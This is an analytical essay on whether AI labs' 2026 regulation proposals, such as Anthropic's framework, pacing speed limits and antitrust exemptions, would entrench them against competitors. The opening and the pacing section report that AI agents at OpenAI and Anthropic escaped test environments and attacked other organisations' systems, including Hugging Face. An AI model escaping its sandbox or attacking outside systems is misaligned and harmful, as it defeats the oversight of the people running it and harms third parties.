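Both labs also got into trouble elsewhere after their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems, as both companies have disclosed. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

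These actions are weaker evidence about favour than the American ones, because even a friendly regulator would have to respond to an attack of this kind. Neither government has made a finding against either company. But the companies' years of expressing public concern about safety did not persuade California or Brussels to leave the matter to them.

### Influence that survived the quarrels

A defender of the capture theory can reply that a company may lose one administration's favour and still have influence elsewhere. Anthropic kept some influence. Seven weeks after Sacks's post, its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified about competition with China before a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reports that Anthropic had hired former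 advisers from Biden's White House. Amodei said that its advisory council also included senior officials from Trump's first administration.

The blacklist did not cut Anthropic off from the executive branch either. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss Mythos, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Four days after the appeals court upheld the blacklisting, Anthropic's leaders signed the White House Accord with Trump.

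Anthropic therefore kept some influence while it was out of favour, but its warnings are not the only possible explanation. Officials wanted Mythos because it was useful for finding software flaws, and former officials are valuable to any company that deals with the government. Meta, whose chief scientist had mocked the fear of extinction, had enough access for Zuckerberg to draft the accord. Supporting the theory would require evidence that Anthropic's warnings won it a benefit unavailable to companies that did not warn. The closest evidence is Lori Trahan's change of mind after the Mythos announcement, but the bill she then wrote would put its heaviest duties on companies like Anthropic.

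### Investors in government

Investors who thought the warnings were exaggerated had better access to the Trump administration than Anthropic did. Sacks was a venture capitalist when he became Trump's AI adviser, and *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) still describes him as one. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) reports that by 2026 Andreessen's firm had become a key adviser on AI to White House officials and Republican congressional aides. The firm manages $90 billion and wants as little regulation as possible.

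The people who had accused the labs of using fear to influence the government ended up with more influence than Anthropic, the lab they accused most often. The best example is the call that Sacks and other technology leaders made to Trump in May 2026, before he cancelled the stronger version of his executive order. Anthropic has had no comparable success with this administration on AI safety rules.

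As a venture capitalist in a government post, Sacks had a conflict of interest much like the one Stretton saw in the congressional fellowships, except that he could advise the president directly, while a fellow worked on a senator's staff. Neither conflict proves that the person acted for his backers. Trump favoured light rules before Sacks advised him, and Blumenthal distrusted large technology companies before a former OpenAI employee joined his office.

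The investors' access also had limits. Within weeks of the May phone calls, the administration restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though Andreessen Horowitz preferred minimal regulation.

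## Would the binding rules that labs proposed in 2026 shut out competitors?

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed binding rules that would exempt almost all start-ups. The rules could still shut out some competitors, mainly companies that publish the weights of very capable models. A later plan for the leading labs to slow down together could also protect them from competition with one another. By early December 2026 no government had enacted these proposals.

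### Anthropic's framework

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Anthropic released a detailed plan alongside the essay. Anthropic's summary, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says the company had supported state transparency laws but no longer thought transparency was enough.

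The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply only to developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's.

These developers would test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a risk report at least every six months, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Each would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, examine the developer's best models, and publish a review that could contradict the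 company.

Anthropic offered several ways for a government agency to enforce this. The agency could act if a company had not completed its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. It could fine the company, stop it from deploying new models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic listed ways to limit this power, such as requiring the agency to sue instead of acting alone.

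A company that had met its duties could release a model without waiting for the agency to reply, so this is not quite a licence. But it is closer to one than SB 53 is, because a missing evaluation could hold up the company's next model. Anthropic acknowledged that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. If there were too few evaluators, a newcomer might have to wait for one while the large labs used those they already knew.

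OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. It compares Anthropic's version to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft.

According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Amodei published his essay on 11 June. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models the next day. Anthropic's framework had already asked that officials hold equally capable models to the same standards and that developers be able to challenge decisions quickly in court.

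### Four developers

The table applies Anthropic's thresholds to four developers with invented figures.

| Invented developer | Largest training run | AI revenue | AI research spending | Does the framework cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | $65 billion | $20 billion | Yes |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $50 million | $200 million | No, because it is too small on both money tests |
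| Open-weight lab | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $100 million | $1.5 billion | Yes, because of its spending |
| Chinese lab | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | $600 million | $700 million | No, because its training run is too small |

The frontier lab would have to do everything on Anthropic's list. The start-up would have no duties under the proposal, although its model is above the threshold at which EU law adds extra duties. Anthropic's proposal would therefore be easier on the start-up than a law already in force.

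The open-weight lab would have the same duties as the frontier lab with a tiny fraction of its revenue. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful could, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. Both can be right, because a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research resembles most start-ups mainly in being young.

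The Chinese lab is not covered because its largest training run is about the size of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. If training its next model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the lab would formally meet both conditions. The developers' duties do not mention foreign companies, and American officials would struggle to enforce them against a company with no offices or customers in the United States. Officials could restrict any service the lab offers there, but people could still download its published weights.

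According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the thresholds would cover only a small number of companies. Among those companies, a compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 4 percent of revenue for one with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.03 percent for one with $65 billion.

Anthropic would also have less to change than most labs, because it already publishes risk reports. The scrubber rule Yandle described similarly favoured eastern coal producers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. That is plausible for competitors just above the thresholds, but the largest ones could afford the same work.

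### What happens as computing gets cheaper

A threshold based only on computation would gradually cover small developers, but Anthropic's financial tests would keep exempting them. Anthropic also wants the $500 million figure to rise with inflation.

A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic asked for safeguards against excessive discretion. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, however, its proposal does not rule out lower thresholds, so it gives small companies less certainty.

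Anthropic also suggested that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense, because the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall. As with Altman's 2023 proposal, the law would then have to either cover small companies or exempt some dangerous models. Anthropic did not say whether the money tests would still apply. A proposal to drop them would be the clearest sign that a rule written for the largest companies was becoming a barrier to start-ups.

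### Safeguards that anyone can remove

The duties in Anthropic's framework do not mention open-weight models either. But the agency could act if a model posed a significant risk "even taking active safeguards into account", and this test would be much harder for open models to pass.

Suppose a closed model and an open one are equally good at writing cyberattacks. The closed model's developer can filter requests, check who its customers are and ban anyone who misuses the service. The open model's developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone can cheaply remove that training. An evaluator who considered these differences might pass the closed model and fail the open one. The requirement to treat equally capable models alike would not prevent this, because both would face the same standard.

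The remedies also work poorly for open models, because no order can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Officials would therefore have a reason to be stricter with open models than with closed ones before release.

An open developer could publish a weaker model, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or wait until defenders had prepared. Any of these might satisfy an evaluator while open models remained some months behind. But GLM-5.3 could already turn published browser fixes into working attacks in 2026, so an evaluator might well have objected to a model like it.

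This part of the proposal comes closest to what Ng and LeCun feared, and Anthropic would gain from weaker open competition. But the rule limits how dangerous a model can be and lets developers choose how to meet that limit, which Yandle considered less suspicious than requiring one technology. Someone who thinks the next open models could help terrorists would want this rule even if Anthropic did not exist, while a person who thinks the risk is small would see it as a ban on open release that spares equally capable closed models.

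### Who would write and judge the tests?

Hassabis proposed a standards body that the AI industry would fund. Industry money could pay for experts whom governments cannot afford, but the companies that paid most might also have the most influence over the standards. They could burden competitors by writing tests that matched their own procedures, or they could write tests so easy that every company would pass and the public would not be protected.

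Altman proposed an international forum. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards on 21 September 2026. Mills also reports that critics saw the labs' proposals as partly a way to entrench themselves, and cites Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere. Even without a licensing requirement, technical standards can shut out competitors if governments or large customers buy only from companies that meet them.

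Dave Karpf, who has written about technology executives' manifestos for years, made the most detailed criticism of industry evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) examined Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators desks at Anthropic and employee-like access. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators paid a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were judging, while evaluators paid the same would depend on its investors. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal.

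Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but objects that Amodei wants only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, and that he trusts the industry to regulate itself. The claim about self-regulation is too strong, because Amodei had called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. Anthropic's June framework also suggested pooled funding, waiting periods before evaluators could take industry jobs, and random assignment in high-stakes cases. But Karpf is right that none of those protections applied to Anthropic's voluntary scheme.

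A draft bill that leaked in October gave him more support. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the confidential text that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Under the draft, labs could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

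Anthropic's spokesperson said that the bill represented the June framework. That is partly true. The framework had offered legislators several options, including narrow grounds for action, and the draft bill took the narrower ones. But it left out much of what would have kept evaluators independent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company promised changes. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that Anthropic, long seen as promoting safety, was on the defensive.

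The draft is weak evidence of a cartel, since a high bar for blocking models protects every developer, including Anthropic's competitors. It is better evidence of attempted capture through rules that are too weak. The attempt did not get far, because the draft leaked and Anthropic's usual allies were the first to object.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress, in a letter that Fortune calls careful and slightly vague. Amodei (2026) took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. He worried that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

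He proposed three steps: evaluators inside each lab, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's. He wanted the labs to have time to make their models safe without giving up their commercial advantage or America's lead.

On 30 November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The government would be able to block risky training, but Amodei still opposed a general pause.

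The effect of a waiting period on competition depends on who has to wait. Suppose a leading lab and a challenger each produce a new generation of models every 180 days, and the challenger is one generation behind. If a 75-day wait added its full length to the leader's schedule, each of the leader's generations would take 255 days, and a challenger exempt from the rule would catch up in about 20 months. If both had to wait, the challenger would stay one generation behind, and the gap would grow from 180 days to 255. The real effects would be smaller, because a lab can do other research while it waits.

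The speed limit would therefore help small companies that the law exempted and hurt large ones trying to overtake the leader. It would also help Chinese developers, unless something slowed them too. Amodei wanted to keep export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills on the subject that he supports. Chinese labs are the competitors Amodei's plan would deliberately hold back, and he says so openly, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

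Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. Labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The limit would stop the leader first and let others catch up, so it would protect the leader less than equal waiting periods would. But the companies that had reached the limit would decide together when to raise it, unless a government did.

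Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The accusation has some merit for a rule that would preserve the ranking of the largest labs, but it is weak as a claim about start-ups, for the reasons in the table. Amodei had anticipated the charge in September, when he wrote that Anthropic advocated regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture.

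The November plan also fits poorly with the idea that the labs want rules to protect them from lawsuits. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. He also wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, which would be better for the states than the leaked October draft.

Some critics who use the word "capture" want the opposite of what Sacks wants. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could enforce existing law much more aggressively. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's legislation but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". If these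 critics are right, the remedy is stricter rules that the labs do not write.

### The antitrust dispute

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly could easily violate it, whatever the agreement's purpose. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support, and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver.

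*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes what followed the essay. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued the three companies and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California.

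Their complaint rests almost entirely on the executives' public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance, and cites the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew about the legal risk. It does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged harm is that paying subscribers would get slower improvements for their money.

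The labs and their supporters have asked for antitrust exemptions that differ widely in scope. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to exempt labs that share information about threats. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for a targeted change of this kind, so that American companies can work together against distillation and the misuse of cyber abilities. By contrast, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

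The administration's word "moat-digging" is reasonable for the broad version. If the leading labs could legally agree on a pace, they could spend less on research without fear of being overtaken. They might also settle on a pace that suited their data centres and investors better than it suited safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". In the Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout argues that the exemption and two other demands, for an AI-only regulator and for preemption of state laws, would together free AI companies from ordinary law.

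Even narrow cooperation can disadvantage outsiders. ProMarket gives the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let about 40 large companies use its Mythos model to find weaknesses in their software. Members could secure their products before outside competitors had access, but Anthropic had a good reason not to give a powerful hacking tool to everyone at once.

The best argument for an antitrust exemption is that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful cooperation. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes one leading developer's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. If each lab will stop only when the others do, the labs have to talk to each other, and antitrust law makes those talks risky. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether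 such cooperation needs special protection or whether existing law can already distinguish it from collusion.

Altman's decision to go ahead without a waiver weakens the claim that the labs need one, but the lawsuit shows that he took a real risk. Congress could avoid much of the problem by setting the waiting period itself. Companies would then obey a public rule, set by officials who answer to voters, instead of agreeing on a private one. Amodei's November proposal moves in this direction by making the speed limit part of a law.

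### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic also acted before any law required it to. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on stronger ones.

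The delay is evidence of sincerity because Anthropic risked losing customers to a better model from OpenAI or Google, neither of which had to wait. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals could have asked for the law and continued training. But the risk was limited, since smaller-scale research went on, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have started on time.

*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is weak evidence about Amodei's motives, because a lab that slows down alone bears the whole burden while its competitors continue and the danger arrives almost as soon. But the estimate supports his claim that pacing needs rules for everyone.

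*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters' observation that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. The shorter period could reflect a sincere company's fear of falling behind or a cynical company's wish for good publicity with little delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading that day, so investors apparently did not expect the measures to hurt the business much. One morning's price is weak evidence, though, especially for shares that had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before.

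Karpf wrote in September that Amodei's concern came second to his commercial ambitions, because he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. The November delay is only partial evidence against this. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic extended the wait to 60 days on its own, or kept to it after a competitor released a better model.

### What had become law

By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted Anthropic's framework, Amodei's speed limit, or an antitrust exemption for a slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had tried to add such an exemption to the annual defence bill. The White House Accord was voluntary, and the FRONTIER Act, the pending bill closest to Anthropic's framework, was still in committee.

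Amodei's November plan also had little support outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics to change in January, when Democrats take control of the House and Senate. Democratic leaders have called for AI legislation, but any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
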